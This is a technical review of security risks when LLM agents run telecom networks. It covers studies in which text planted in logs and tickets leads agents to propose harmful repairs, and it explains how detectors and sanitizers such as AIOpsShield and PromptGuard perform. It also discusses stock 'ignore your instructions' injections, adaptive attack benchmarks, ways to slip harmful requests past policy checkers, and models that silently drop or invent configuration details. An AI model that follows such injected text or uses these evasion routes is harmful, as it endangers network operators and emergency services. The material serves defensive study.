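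The experiments tested three harmful repairs: adding a software source that the attacker controls, rolling back to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting. The targets were the social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service, all from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for IT operations agents. Two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each ran with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash adds workflow supervision and can use past failures to guide later steps. Running each of the 36 combinations five times gave 180 trials.

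The attack succeeded in 90% of them on average. (The paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make it 89%.) The choice of application and model made the most difference:

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

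The hotel-booking service was the hardest target because visitors could influence only one kind of record, a trace containing the web addresses they requested. Web addresses replace spaces and many other characters with codes, which garbled the planted text, and the agent sometimes ignored it. In the online shop, about 5.5 records with planted text appeared for every 100 requests, yet the attack succeeded 92% of the time, so a low share of tainted records is weak evidence that a system is safe.

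The attack also worked without an alert. When the agent ran on a schedule and looked for problems by itself, it adopted the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs. Those runs used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had best resisted the attack in the main tests.

Pasquini and colleagues replaced their injected text with ten stock phrases from public sources, which tell a model to disregard its instructions or play a character without rules. They used the easiest target, an agent with GPT-4o and ReAct, and switched off the external safeguards so that any resistance came from the model. None of the attempts worked, although the same model usually accepted a false diagnosis. In just over half of the attempts, the agent recognized the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures.

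A trial counted as a success when the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, whether or not anyone carried it out. The 90% is thus the rate at which the attacker deceived the agent. Another LLM compared the repairs, and a manual check of 20 runs found no errors. The study did not include human reviewers of the kind that the propose level requires. However, the agents often added correct details to the false diagnosis that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. These details might make the recommendation more convincing to a reviewer, or to a second agent that received it.

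It's less clear how well the numbers apply to a telecom network. The test applications had no real faults, so the agent had no true cause to find instead of the planted explanation. In a live network, an agent might find a failed fiber link or a recent configuration change first. Phones also communicate with the core through signaling messages, which have stricter formats than web requests. The name of a data network, for instance, is short and follows the rules for internet domain names. The hotel-booking result suggests that such limits reduce the risk but don't remove it.

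Edge applications look much more like the test systems, since they also run as small services behind web interfaces. Tickets, which mobile operators accept from customers every day, may be a greater risk. Pasquini and colleagues describe an agent that starts work from a user's ticket as the case that gives the attacker the most control over timing and content, though they didn't measure it.

### Filters that missed the text, and a sanitizer that removes it

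Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors that an operator could use to screen telemetry before the agent reads it. They ran each detector on every line that the system returned to the agent. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of the planted text. DataSentinel, a research method that trains an LLM against simulated attackers, caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

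The detectors look for signs of injection, such as an attempt to override the agent's task. A false diagnosis fits that task, so it may show none of those signs. The detectors may also have done worse because they checked each line separately, since an error message that explains how to repair the system stands out more next to ordinary error messages. Even so, a filter that checks each line without context is easy to add to an existing product, and these results give an operator little reason to rely on one.

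AIOpsShield, the defense that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes all text that an outsider could have written, instead of trying to recognize which text is hostile. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack tools against their own system with a unique but harmless string in place of the hostile text. They then search all the logs, measurements and traces for the string to find where an outsider can write.

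An LLM then drafts a template for each type of record to separate the fields the system generated from those an outsider can fill. For strictly structured records, ordinary software derives the template and the LLM only labels the fields. When the agent requests telemetry, the shield matches each record to its template and replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty failures. Engineers can read the original records.

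The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks, none succeeded. They then ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 repair tasks without any attack, three times each. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 with it.

That is a weak test of whether the labels hide anything useful. The 12 tasks come from only two faults, a misconfigured port and an unregistered database user. On five of them, the agent failed every time with or without the shield, so those tasks couldn't have shown a loss. An outsider's text can also be the clue to a fault. For example, if a phone vendor ships an update with a misspelled data network name, thousands of connections will fail because of the misspelling. The agent would see only that all the phones had requested the same unknown name. It might still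 find the fault, but it would have to ask a person to read the original records.

The protection also depends on how complete the setup was. A field that the defender's tools never reached has no template, so its contents go straight to the agent. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can access the source code and know the system. An operator that buys its core from one vendor and its base stations from another often lacks that access. New software versions can add error messages, so the operator has to repeat the setup after upgrades. The researchers recommend checking the templates by hand because they can't guarantee that each one will parse every input correctly. Some telemetry may have too little structure for a template.

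For the operations agent, the shield best suits the log row of the input table, and other inputs need other defenses. Pasquini and colleagues say that the shield can't stop an attacker who corrupts another source of the agent's input or installs a malicious tool. It's also a poor fit for tickets, because replacing the customer's description with "Complaint#12" would remove the information the agent needs. Nor does it help with false numbers, as in the cell reports that Aizikovich and colleagues manipulated, because the problem there is the values rather than the wording.

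### PromptGuard and the radio controller

*PROMPTGUARD*, which Wang, Wu and colleagues presented at a security workshop in February 2026, studies this problem in the radio network. The work is unrelated to Meta's filter of nearly the same name. It considers an xApp in the near-real-time RIC that uses an LLM to divide a cell's capacity among slices. It assumes that the base stations, the RIC and the model are secure, and that the attacker can only add text to what the model reads.

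In their formal model, *x* is the prompt that the xApp builds in each round from telemetry, earlier decisions and other context. The LLM is a function *F*, and its output *F(x)* is the number of radio resource blocks that each slice receives, which together can't exceed the cell's total. The attacker appends text *e*, so the model reads *x* followed by *e*, written *x ⊕ e*. The attacker wants

*F(x ⊕ e) ≠ F(x)*

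and wants the change to push the reliability of a high-priority slice toward zero. Reliability here means the share of recent moments when the slice's utility stayed at or above a minimum. For the priority slice, utility follows an S-shaped curve:

*U = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(achieved rate − requested rate + b)))*

In the experiment, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 6.5, the requested rate is 30 Mbps and the minimum utility is 0.6. These values imply that the slice counts as reliable when it gets about 24 Mbps or more. At 15 Mbps, its utility is below 0.001.

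The definition of an attack needs the reliability condition as well as the inequality, because the inequality alone would also count harmless changes as attacks. An LLM may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and a true new measurement should change the allocation.

Wang and colleagues divide the attacks into three classes:

- **Status deception** adds made-up telemetry, so that the model misjudges the state of the network. This is false evidence.
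- **Instruction injection** adds a command about how to allocate capacity.
- **Context override** tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, usually along with a new command.

PromptGuard is a separate xApp that checks each prompt before it reaches the LLM that allocates capacity. It uses its own LLM to split the prompt into descriptions and instructions, then estimates the probability that the instructions fall outside what the operator allows. If the estimate reaches a threshold (0.7 in the experiment), PromptGuard intervenes by deleting the instructions and passing on the rest, isolating the source of the text, or bypassing the allocating LLM and using a fixed rule.

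The researchers tested this on OpenAI Cellular, an open-source O-RAN testbed that is not a product of the company OpenAI. GPT-4o allocated capacity between two users' slices, which had targets of 30 and 10 Mbps. At about 100 seconds, the system created the slices and split the capacity evenly, which cut the priority user to 15 Mbps. The LLM began to adjust the shares at about 150 seconds, and the researchers injected the hostile text at about 220 seconds. With PromptGuard, the priority user kept about 25 Mbps, just above the level that counts as reliable.

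The user's rate didn't recover properly without protection or with two statistical detectors. One detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other flags unusual swings in the allocations.

The attack in this test was crude. The paper's one example is a plain sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and allocate capacity at random. Pasquini and colleagues found that such orders never worked on their GPT-4o agent, so it's surprising that one worked on GPT-4o here. The likely reason is how the prompt was built. In the paper's example, the order comes right after the real objective, in the same block of text, where little distinguishes it from the task. In the AIOps study, the order was inside an error message that a tool had returned. Developers may therefore be able to stop the crudest attacks with little effort by keeping the task and the telemetry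 in separately marked parts of the prompt.

The checker is also an LLM that has to read the hostile text, so it has the same basic weakness. An attacker who knows about it can write text aimed at both models, perhaps by describing an unauthorized change as one the operator has already approved. In the version that did best, GPT-4o was both the checker and the protected model, so phrasing that fooled one might well fool the other. Wang and colleagues found that a reasoning model, o3, did worse as the checker. They attribute GPT-4o's advantage to its training in the instruction hierarchy, which is the same training the checker is meant to back up.

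Status deception is a bigger gap. The decision rule scores only the instructions in a prompt. A false report that the priority slice is idle contains no instruction, so the rule as written gives PromptGuard no reason to block it. If PromptGuard does intervene for some other reason, it deletes the instructions and forwards the descriptions, including the false one. The fixed rule that replaces the LLM in an emergency also takes those descriptions as input. The design lists false telemetry as a threat, but neither its decision rule nor the example attack addresses it. A minimum share for the priority slice, set in a policy gate, would limit the damage even if the false report went undetected.

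According to the abstract, PromptGuard is highly accurate and meets O-RAN's latency requirements. The results cover data rates, utility and reliability, but not response times, detection rates or false alarm rates. PromptGuard adds a second LLM call to a loop that must finish in less than a second. Wang and colleagues describe a lightweight checker that runs locally, but their experiment used GPT-4o on a university's remote service. They report that the time between allocations depended on how long the LLM took to respond, and they leave smaller models and less frequent checks to future work. The small local model that Dayaratne and colleagues tested was fast enough for this loop but poor at detecting attacks.

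### How often current models follow injected instructions

Both studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Pasquini and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in August 2025 and tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Developers have since trained their models heavily against injection. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to search for injections that work, and trains new models to resist them.

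In OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had resisted 96.23% of the indirect attacks. But an attacker can try again, and if each indirect attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, about 330 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a burst of them may attract attention, but an outsider who can write hundreds of entries to error logs can easily make that many attempts.

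The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark that accounts for repeated attempts. The company held public competitions in which people attacked AI agents, then kept about 1,800 indirect injections that worked across several models. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data, when agents write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

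| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% |

Gray Swan ran the tests, but the developers published the figures in their own reports, OpenAI for the GPT models and Anthropic for the others. OpenAI's version of Astra had its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without protections specific to injection. The Claude models did have classifiers that send some sensitive requests to an older model, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Anthropic reports that most competing models fell between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts.

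Tool use is the most relevant part for the operations agent, and Fable 5.1's rate there was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. Most of its failures came from operating a computer through the screen. Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and it also reports results from Shade, an adaptive Gray Swan tool that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's products add probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before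 the model acts. With these probes on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios.

Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since a real attacker rarely gets to practice on the target or try 200 times unnoticed. That is fair for most outsiders, but if a telecom supplier sells the same agent to several operators, an attacker who bought or copied it could practice for as long as they liked. The test also reverses part of the ranking. Without probes, attacks succeeded in only 7 of the 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5, which is cheaper to run, and in 27 against Opus 5. An operator can't assume that the most capable model, or the one with the best score on the fixed benchmark, will best resist an attacker who adapts.

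Many telecom systems don't use these models. The intent system by Townsend and Manias runs on Mistral 7B, and Dayaratne and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. Small open models suit operators because they respond quickly and keep network data in-house. But the rates above don't cover them, and a small model without years of training against injection is likely to do considerably worse.

The laboratories' rates also cover only malicious instructions in what the model reads, which is how both companies define injection. They count how often the model follows those instructions, but neither reports how often it accepts a false statement about a slice or a wrong explanation for a fault. GPT-4o was already rejecting stock injection phrases when it accepted the planted repairs in 96% of runs, so better resistance to malicious instructions may not help a model reject false evidence. GPT-4.1's better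 result of 84% suggests that more capable models notice more of the inconsistencies in tainted logs. Current models would probably do better still, but a well-written ticket from a real customer might contain no inconsistencies.

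## Unsafe changes from honest requests

A threat model that lists only attackers leaves out human error, a common cause of network failures. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarizes the major incidents that European operators reported to their regulators. Human error caused 35 of the 188 incidents that year, and malicious action caused 15. Human error also led to more lost user-hours, 402 million against 184 million. Faulty software changes and updates accounted for 341 million of the human-error total, while the malicious losses came mainly from arson, cut cables and cable theft. The operators' reports focus on outages, so they include little about intruders who steal data without interrupting service.

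A single configuration error can disrupt a network nationwide. At 2:42 a.m. on February 22, 2024, AT&T Mobility made a network change containing such an error, and a nationwide outage began three minutes later. The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and cut off devices used by first responders. It lasted at least twelve hours, according to a notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers...*, 2024). The FCC concluded that established practices, such as testing changes and having a colleague review them, could probably have prevented or limited the outage.

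An LLM makes it easier to request a change without understanding it. Someone who writes router configuration by hand has to know the syntax and usually learns some of the surrounding rules along the way, but an engineer who types a request in plain language may know neither. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) therefore bases its threat model on a "benign but fallible insider", a legitimate user who can't know every rule in a large network. The operations agent's threat model should include the same kind of user.

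Suppose an engineer asks the agent to let the logistics company's scanners reach the port server this evening. The request can go wrong in four ways, and detecting each one requires different information.

| Failure | What might happen | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | There are two port servers, and the model picks one | An answer from the engineer |
| Mistranslation | The engineer wrote 18:00, and the model enters 08:00 | A comparison of the command with the request |
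| Invented detail | The model also opens remote login, which nobody requested | The same comparison, looking for additions |
| Broken standing rule | The command is exactly right, but an existing policy keeps contractors' devices off that server | The operator's other policies and the current state of the network |

### Ambiguous wording

A request to change access rules can be ambiguous even when every word in it is clear. A router compares each packet with a list of rules, starting at the top, and applies the first one that matches. If the list already blocks all outside companies from the port server, a new rule allowing the scanners works only if it is placed above that block. In that position, it might also override a narrower block that someone added for a stolen scanner. The engineer's request doesn't specify where the new rule should go.

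Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* that this problem would remain even if LLMs translated perfectly. In a large cloud provider's network, they found that 69 of 237 access lists had at least one overlap between rules, and 48 had more than 20. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 lists contained overlapping rules with opposite actions. That share falls to about 18.6% without the simplest cases, such as a rule permitting one computer placed above a general block.

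Their prototype, Clarify, has GPT-4 write the new rule in isolation. Conventional software then finds a case that the router would treat differently depending on the rule's position, and asks the user which result they want. In their example, the router accepts a route if the new rule is at the top of the list and rejects it if the rule is at the bottom. In the full method, each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions, so about seven questions would place a rule that overlaps 100 others. The prototype can only choose between the top and the bottom, and Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration. But it has the advantage of not relying on the LLM to notice the ambiguity.

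Small models often fail to notice when a request is unclear or can't be met. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested ten open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 716 requests to place a service on a small cluster of edge and cloud servers. The correct response to 195 of these requests was to return no requirements, because they were ambiguous, contradictory or garbled, or asked for something the system didn't support. The best setup rejected 191 of the 195. With a plain prompt and no worked examples, the models rejected between 0% and 80%.

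Across all models and prompts, 3,351 of 7,800 answers to the faulty requests contained requirements anyway. The model often kept the part it could parse and silently dropped the rest. In 363 answers to contradictory requests, it included both halves of the contradiction.

### Mistranslation and invented details

A harmful mistranslation can be very small. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, compare two Juniper switch commands that are identical except that one ends in 10 and the other in 1. The first lets the switch accept ten device addresses on a port, and the second only one. Both are valid, and ROUGE-1, a common measure of word overlap, scores them as 93% alike.

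Correct syntax is weak evidence of a correct translation. In *INTA*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025) used LLM agents to convert router configurations from Nokia's format to Huawei's. The output was 98.15% correct in syntax and command placement, but it matched only 84.72% of the commands in the reference translations. Some of the commands that didn't match may have been equivalent alternatives.

A fairer test is whether the network then behaves as intended. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let agents configure emulated networks of several devices, inspect the results and fix their own mistakes, then used hidden tests to check the network's behavior. The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed every test on 85% of the 480 tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that an operator could run in-house, did so on only 5% to 9%. On the tasks it failed, the DeepSeek agent still passed about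 three quarters of the tests on average, so a quick check might miss the fault. The study covered only two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, and the strongest current models may do better.

Some agents failed because they changed details the task specified. One replaced the link addresses in its instructions with its own scheme. The new addresses were consistent with each other, but traffic that depended on the original ones no longer had the right next hop.

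Ahmed and colleagues separate inventions like this from ordinary mistakes by counting a requirement as invented only if neither the request nor the network data supports it. In one case, the request was to keep processor use below 40%, and the model added that the service must run at the edge. With the best setups, about 1% of responses contained an invented requirement, compared with 61% for the two Llama 3 models, averaged over all the prompts. Combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate for almost every model.

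An LLM may also invent configurations when documentation is missing. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), a case study at a large demonstration network, a chatbot often produced wrong configurations for devices without public configuration manuals. Telecom vendors often restrict their manuals to customers, so a model may have learned less about an operator's core equipment than about a common office router.

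### When a correct translation breaks a standing rule

The last failure in the table can follow a perfect translation. It belongs to the resolution stage, where software checks a new request against existing ones. To define it, Zhang, Hu and Gu write each policy as a tuple:

*P = (s, a, o, τ)*

Here *s* is the subject, *a* the action, *o* the object and *τ* a condition, such as a time window or a priority. The engineer's request becomes (logistics scanners, ALLOW, port server, 18:00–22:00). The operator already has a library *L* of standing policies, *P₁* to *Pₙ*. The network's state, *σ*, consists of its topology, the groups that its users and resources belong to, and the capacity of each link. A new policy violates the library if

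*∃ Pᵢ ∈ L : Conflict(P_new, Pᵢ; σ)*

The condition holds when at least one existing policy conflicts with the new one, given the state of the network. It includes the state because two policies may not look contradictory without it. For example, a standing policy that blocks contractors from the port server conflicts with the request only if the scanners are in the contractors group. Group membership is recorded in a directory, not in either policy.

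Zhang, Hu and Gu built a benchmark of 2,224 samples in which a model has to decide whether two policies conflict. They generated the requests synthetically, using the layouts of real campus, enterprise and wide-area networks. They group six types of violation into three classes of threat.

| Threat class | Violation type | What conflicts | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | Negation | One policy allows what another denies | 57 |
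| | Hierarchical | Permission for one member overrides a block on its group | 63 |
| | Synonym | The policies use different names for the same service, such as "ssh" and "secure shell" | 53 |
| Isolation bypass | Path | The policies require incompatible security devices along a route | 87 |
| Denial of service | Time | Overlapping time windows have contradictory effects | 50 |
| | Quality of service | Bandwidth commitments exceed a link's capacity | 90 |

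These add up to 400, but the paper gives the total as 437. The difference comes from the campus data, where the types sum to 200 and the stated total is 237. The campus data also has 37 negation cases, so perhaps someone counted those twice.

### How many violations the models missed

Zhang, Hu and Gu report in their abstract that fine-tuned LLMs missed 35–48% of violations, but later in the paper that range describes three older systems that don't use LLMs. In their detailed results, the LLMs missed between 32% and 58% across ten combinations of model and method, and the only fine-tuned model, a version of GPT-4.1, missed 57%. It's safest to conclude that the LLMs missed roughly a third to well over half of violations. The other models were small ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-3B, and are now old.

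A random forest, a conventional classifier trained on labeled examples, missed only 6% of the unsafe requests, though it wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. It did worse on unfamiliar requests, and its F1 score fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 when the researchers changed the mix of services.

Fine-tuning helped more with translation, but the paper gives two F1 scores for the same model, 0.86 in a table and 0.67 in the text. Each is consistent with the precision and recall reported beside it, so they may come from different runs. Both beat an older neural network's 0.60. However, the scores use ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, so a wrong digit barely lowers them.

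Zhang, Hu and Gu attribute the missed violations to a lack of reliable access to the network's state, rather than to poor logic. A model can work out that a block on a group covers its members, but not who the members are. It can't tell that two data flows with different endpoints share a router unless it knows the routes.

One of their examples is weaker evidence for this. One policy guarantees a student dormitory 40 Mbps, and another caps it at 60 Mbps. The researchers instructed their own system to treat this as a conflict on a 100 Mbps link because the two numbers add up to the link's capacity. But a cap doesn't reserve bandwidth, so the dormitory could use 50 Mbps without breaking either policy. If the benchmark's labels follow the same rule, some of the answers counted as missing a violation were reasonable, and the researchers' system had an advantage because its prompt included the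 rule.

### What live network state adds

That system, NetInspector, keeps a current record of the topology, group memberships, access rules and bandwidth limits. An LLM queries the record through six tools, for example to list a group's members or find the route between two points. The LLM must make at least one query before it gives a verdict. The researchers compared NetInspector with a simple prompt and with a prompt that contained the raw network state.

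| Model | Missed violations (of 437): simple prompt | State in prompt | State queried | False alarms (of 1,787): simple prompt | State in prompt | State queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 23 | 19 | 57 | 144 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 | 49 | 53 | 5 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 | 87 | 66 | 11 | 72 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 76 | 84 | 83 | 135 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 105 | 116 | 573 | 154 | 83 |

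Four of the five models missed fewer violations with NetInspector. Gemini missed more, but with the simple prompt it had flagged almost a third of the safe requests, so its low number of misses there was of little use. Most of the improvement in the other models came from having the network state at all. Querying it through tools mainly reduced false alarms, and GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B missed slightly more violations when they used the tools. But a large operator couldn't fit its whole network into a prompt, so it would probably need them.

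The paper describes the reduction in misses as "over 30%" in one place and over 30 percentage points in another. The table shows a reduction of over 30% for every model except Gemini, but a drop of over 30 percentage points only for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 39% to 4%.

Suppose engineers submit 1,000 requests, 50 of which conflict with a standing policy. A checker that misses 40% of the conflicts blocks 30 and lets 20 through. If it also flags 5% of the 950 safe requests, staff must review about 78 warnings, only 30 of which identify real conflicts. Over 900 requests pass, and about 98% of them are harmless, so engineers could easily come to trust the checker despite its misses. At Haiku's 4% miss rate, about two conflicting requests would get through. These inputs are invented, and the true share of conflicting requests will differ between operators.

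NetInspector also has to search a large library quickly, so before calling the LLM it discards every standing policy that shares no named entity with the new one. This removes about 90% of the checks, but with 100 policies a verdict still takes 22 to 107 seconds, depending on the model. Zhang, Hu and Gu argue that discarding these policies is safe, but one of their examples is a conflict between two flows with different endpoints that meet at a shared router. Unless the software looks up routes and group members first, the filter could hide conflicts that NetInspector is meant to find. The evaluation measures how many checks the filter saves, but not whether it causes NetInspector to miss violations.

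Because the system compares policies in pairs, it can also miss a conflict among three. Any two reservations of 40 Mbps fit on a 100 Mbps link, but three exceed its capacity. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes five kinds of conflict in O-RAN radio networks, including a similar one in which an xApp can satisfy each of several policies alone but not all of them under current conditions. For links, Zhang, Hu and Gu suggest keeping a running total of reservations. They did not test NetInspector on a production network, and they expect it to miss more in real deployments than their benchmark suggests.

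### Uncertainty as a warning signal

An operator might also look for signs that the model itself is unsure. Alsamarneh and Alhussein fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write commands for one type of Juniper switch. They then tested it on 198 requests with controlled amounts of ambiguity. For each request, the model generated *K* answers, where *K* was 5, 10 or 30, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed:

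*U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K*

Here *p(c)* is the share of answers that are command *c*. *U* is 0 if all the answers are identical and 1 if they are all different. If four of five answers agree, *U* is about 0.31.

The model's commands exactly matched the reference 19–24% of the time in most settings, and 66–67% when the prompt included a template of the right command. Requests with more disagreement (higher *U*) tended to have more errors. Setting aside the requests with the highest *U* reduced the error rate in the rest by more than setting aside requests at random. The rank correlation between *U* and accuracy was between −0.25 and −0.40 without the template and between −0.52 and −0.59 with it, so *U* was a useful but far from decisive sign of errors. Five answers per request worked nearly as well as 30, so the method needs fairly little computation.

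*U* is much less useful for deciding whether a particular command is safe to deploy. With 30 answers and no template, the gap between the model's apparent confidence and its accuracy averaged 56 to 59 percentage points. Alsamarneh and Alhussein explain that agreement can't reveal an error the model makes consistently. If the model writes the same wrong command 30 times, *U* is 0. An operator with time to review 50 commands a day could use *U* to choose which 50, but shouldn't deploy the others just because the answers agreed.

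The researchers also measured the model's uncertainty about each word as it wrote a command. Uncertainty about values, such as a port number, tended to be higher when the request left them out. Uncertainty about command keywords tended to be higher when the task was described unclearly, though this link was weaker. An agent could use this difference to ask a specific question, such as which port the engineer means, instead of asking the engineer to rephrase the whole request.

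None of this helps when the model translates a request correctly but the request breaks a standing rule. The model can assign high confidence to the correct command even if it has no information that the scanners belong to a blocked group.

### Could an attacker use the same blind spots?

An attacker could plausibly get a harmful change approved by making a request that looks ordinary. The logistics company, for example, might request access for one scanner by its network address, without mentioning that the scanner belongs to a contractor. Or it might request several small capacity guarantees that each fit on their own but together leave too little for the priority slice. These requests contain no hidden instruction and no false statement, so neither an injection filter nor a fact check would flag them.

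This is an inference from studies of honest users. Zhang, Hu and Gu warn that an attacker might exploit a model's confusion between individual and group limits, but they exclude malicious requests from their threat model and didn't test any. The closest evidence comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who rewrote all 716 of their requests in three more natural styles, such as a hurried list with typos or a message with some friendly context. The rewrites kept each request's meaning and any fault it contained, but the rejection rate for faulty requests still fell in 15 of 16 setups, by up to 18.8 percentage points. In the more robust setups, which had worked examples, it fell by 4.4 to 11.4 points. Reordering a request or turning it into a list made contradictions harder for the models to spot, and friendly sentences around a garbled request made it look normal.

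Nobody in that experiment was trying to deceive the models, and an attacker who tried many wordings might succeed more often. But the faults were contradictions and unclear wording, not violations of a security policy, so the numbers may not apply to such violations. An outsider would also need some idea of which policies exist, but could learn this by trial and error, especially if the agent explains its refusals.

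Identity checks would accept these requests, as they accepted the hostile ticket, and would also accept a request from another program that an attacker had taken over. *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) makes this argument about a permitted but compromised LLM agent, which can alter a request or write its own. Software that reliably compares each change with the standing policies would block the harmful ones regardless of the requester's intent. Without it, an investigator might find only an ordinary request from an authorized account, with no evidence of whether the requester was careless or malicious.

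## Agents with too much authority, and attacks that spread between them

A hostile ticket and a careless request do the same damage if they lead to the same tool call. How much damage that call can do depends on the permissions the operator gave the agent. The table below shows what the logistics company's ticket could do under five setups, assuming the model treats everything in it as true.

| What the operations agent may do | Worst likely result of the hostile ticket |
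|---|---|
| Read telemetry and tickets | An engineer gets a wrong diagnosis, or private data ends up in a reply |
| Propose slice shares | An engineer approves the cut to the priority slice |
| Set slice shares around the port | Emergency crews lose capacity around the port |
| Set slice shares in every cell | Emergency crews lose capacity across the country |
| Write any configuration over O1 | Cells shut down, or the operator loses contact with them |

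The attacker would have to change only a few words of the ticket to go from one row to the next. Which row applies depends on how the operator set up the agent's account.

An agent's authority is harder to determine when it can call other agents. If an operations agent can't change a router but can ask a transport agent to do it, the operations agent's real authority includes everything the transport agent will do on request. An operator therefore has to trace an agent's connections to other agents as well as check its own permissions.

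### How agents connect to tools and to each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The agent's software adds this list to the model's prompt and sends the model's tool calls to the server. Mayhoub and colleagues describe MCP as a way to give models in O-RAN live measurements, configuration files and logs, and to let them trigger selected management functions. *ORION* (2026), which presents an O-RAN system that uses MCP, adds that operators could open some of their tools to outside companies.

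Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for passing tasks between agents. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, agents use MCP to reach internal tools and data, and A2A to coordinate with each other across organizational boundaries. Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it requires.

*Tool Use as Action* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) combined both protocols in a test core network. A host agent took requests, a monitoring agent inspected the core's functions, and an execution agent could start, stop or reconfigure them. The researchers switched off the AMF, the function that registers phones and tracks their movements, then asked the host agent to check it and start it if necessary. The host agent forwarded the request to the monitoring agent as an ordinary sentence. The monitoring agent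 called a tool, which returned a structured result showing that the AMF was inactive, and replied in free text that the AMF seemed inactive and would need to be started. The host agent then passed the job to the execution agent, which started the AMF. The whole sequence took 12.8 seconds on average, mostly because of the LLM, a small open model called Mistral Nemo.

The system worked as intended, but a monitoring agent that had read planted text could send a false conclusion along the same route. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026) makes the general point that a conclusion can be transmitted without error and still be a hallucination.

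*Tele-LLM-Hub* (Gajjar, Shen and Shah, 2025) proposes TeleMCP, a telecom extension of MCP designed to turn logs and packet captures into compact objects with fixed fields. The record of a signaling message, for example, contains its protocol, name, time and direction. TeleMCP tags the objects with their origin, and the system's designer chooses which fields the agents share. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) reports that TeleMCP used about 81% fewer tokens than plain MCP in an automated test of O-RAN equipment. The TeleMCP proposal doesn't specify any authentication.

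| Protocol | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The caller has a valid token for this server, with the required permissions | Whether the tool's description and results are honest, and whose text led to the call |
| TeleMCP | Nothing by itself, though it tags data with its origin | Whether the tag and the data are true |
| A2A | Which client is calling, and that a signed agent card is genuine | Whether the card's owner deserves trust, and who originally asked for the task |

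Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When a server uses it over the web, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to request a token for that specific server and the server to reject tokens meant for any other. Someone who steals the agent's token for the ticketing system therefore can't use it to change slice shares. The July 2026 version also tightened the checks on which authorization server issued a response. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these changes apply established web practice to agents and add no new kind of authorization.

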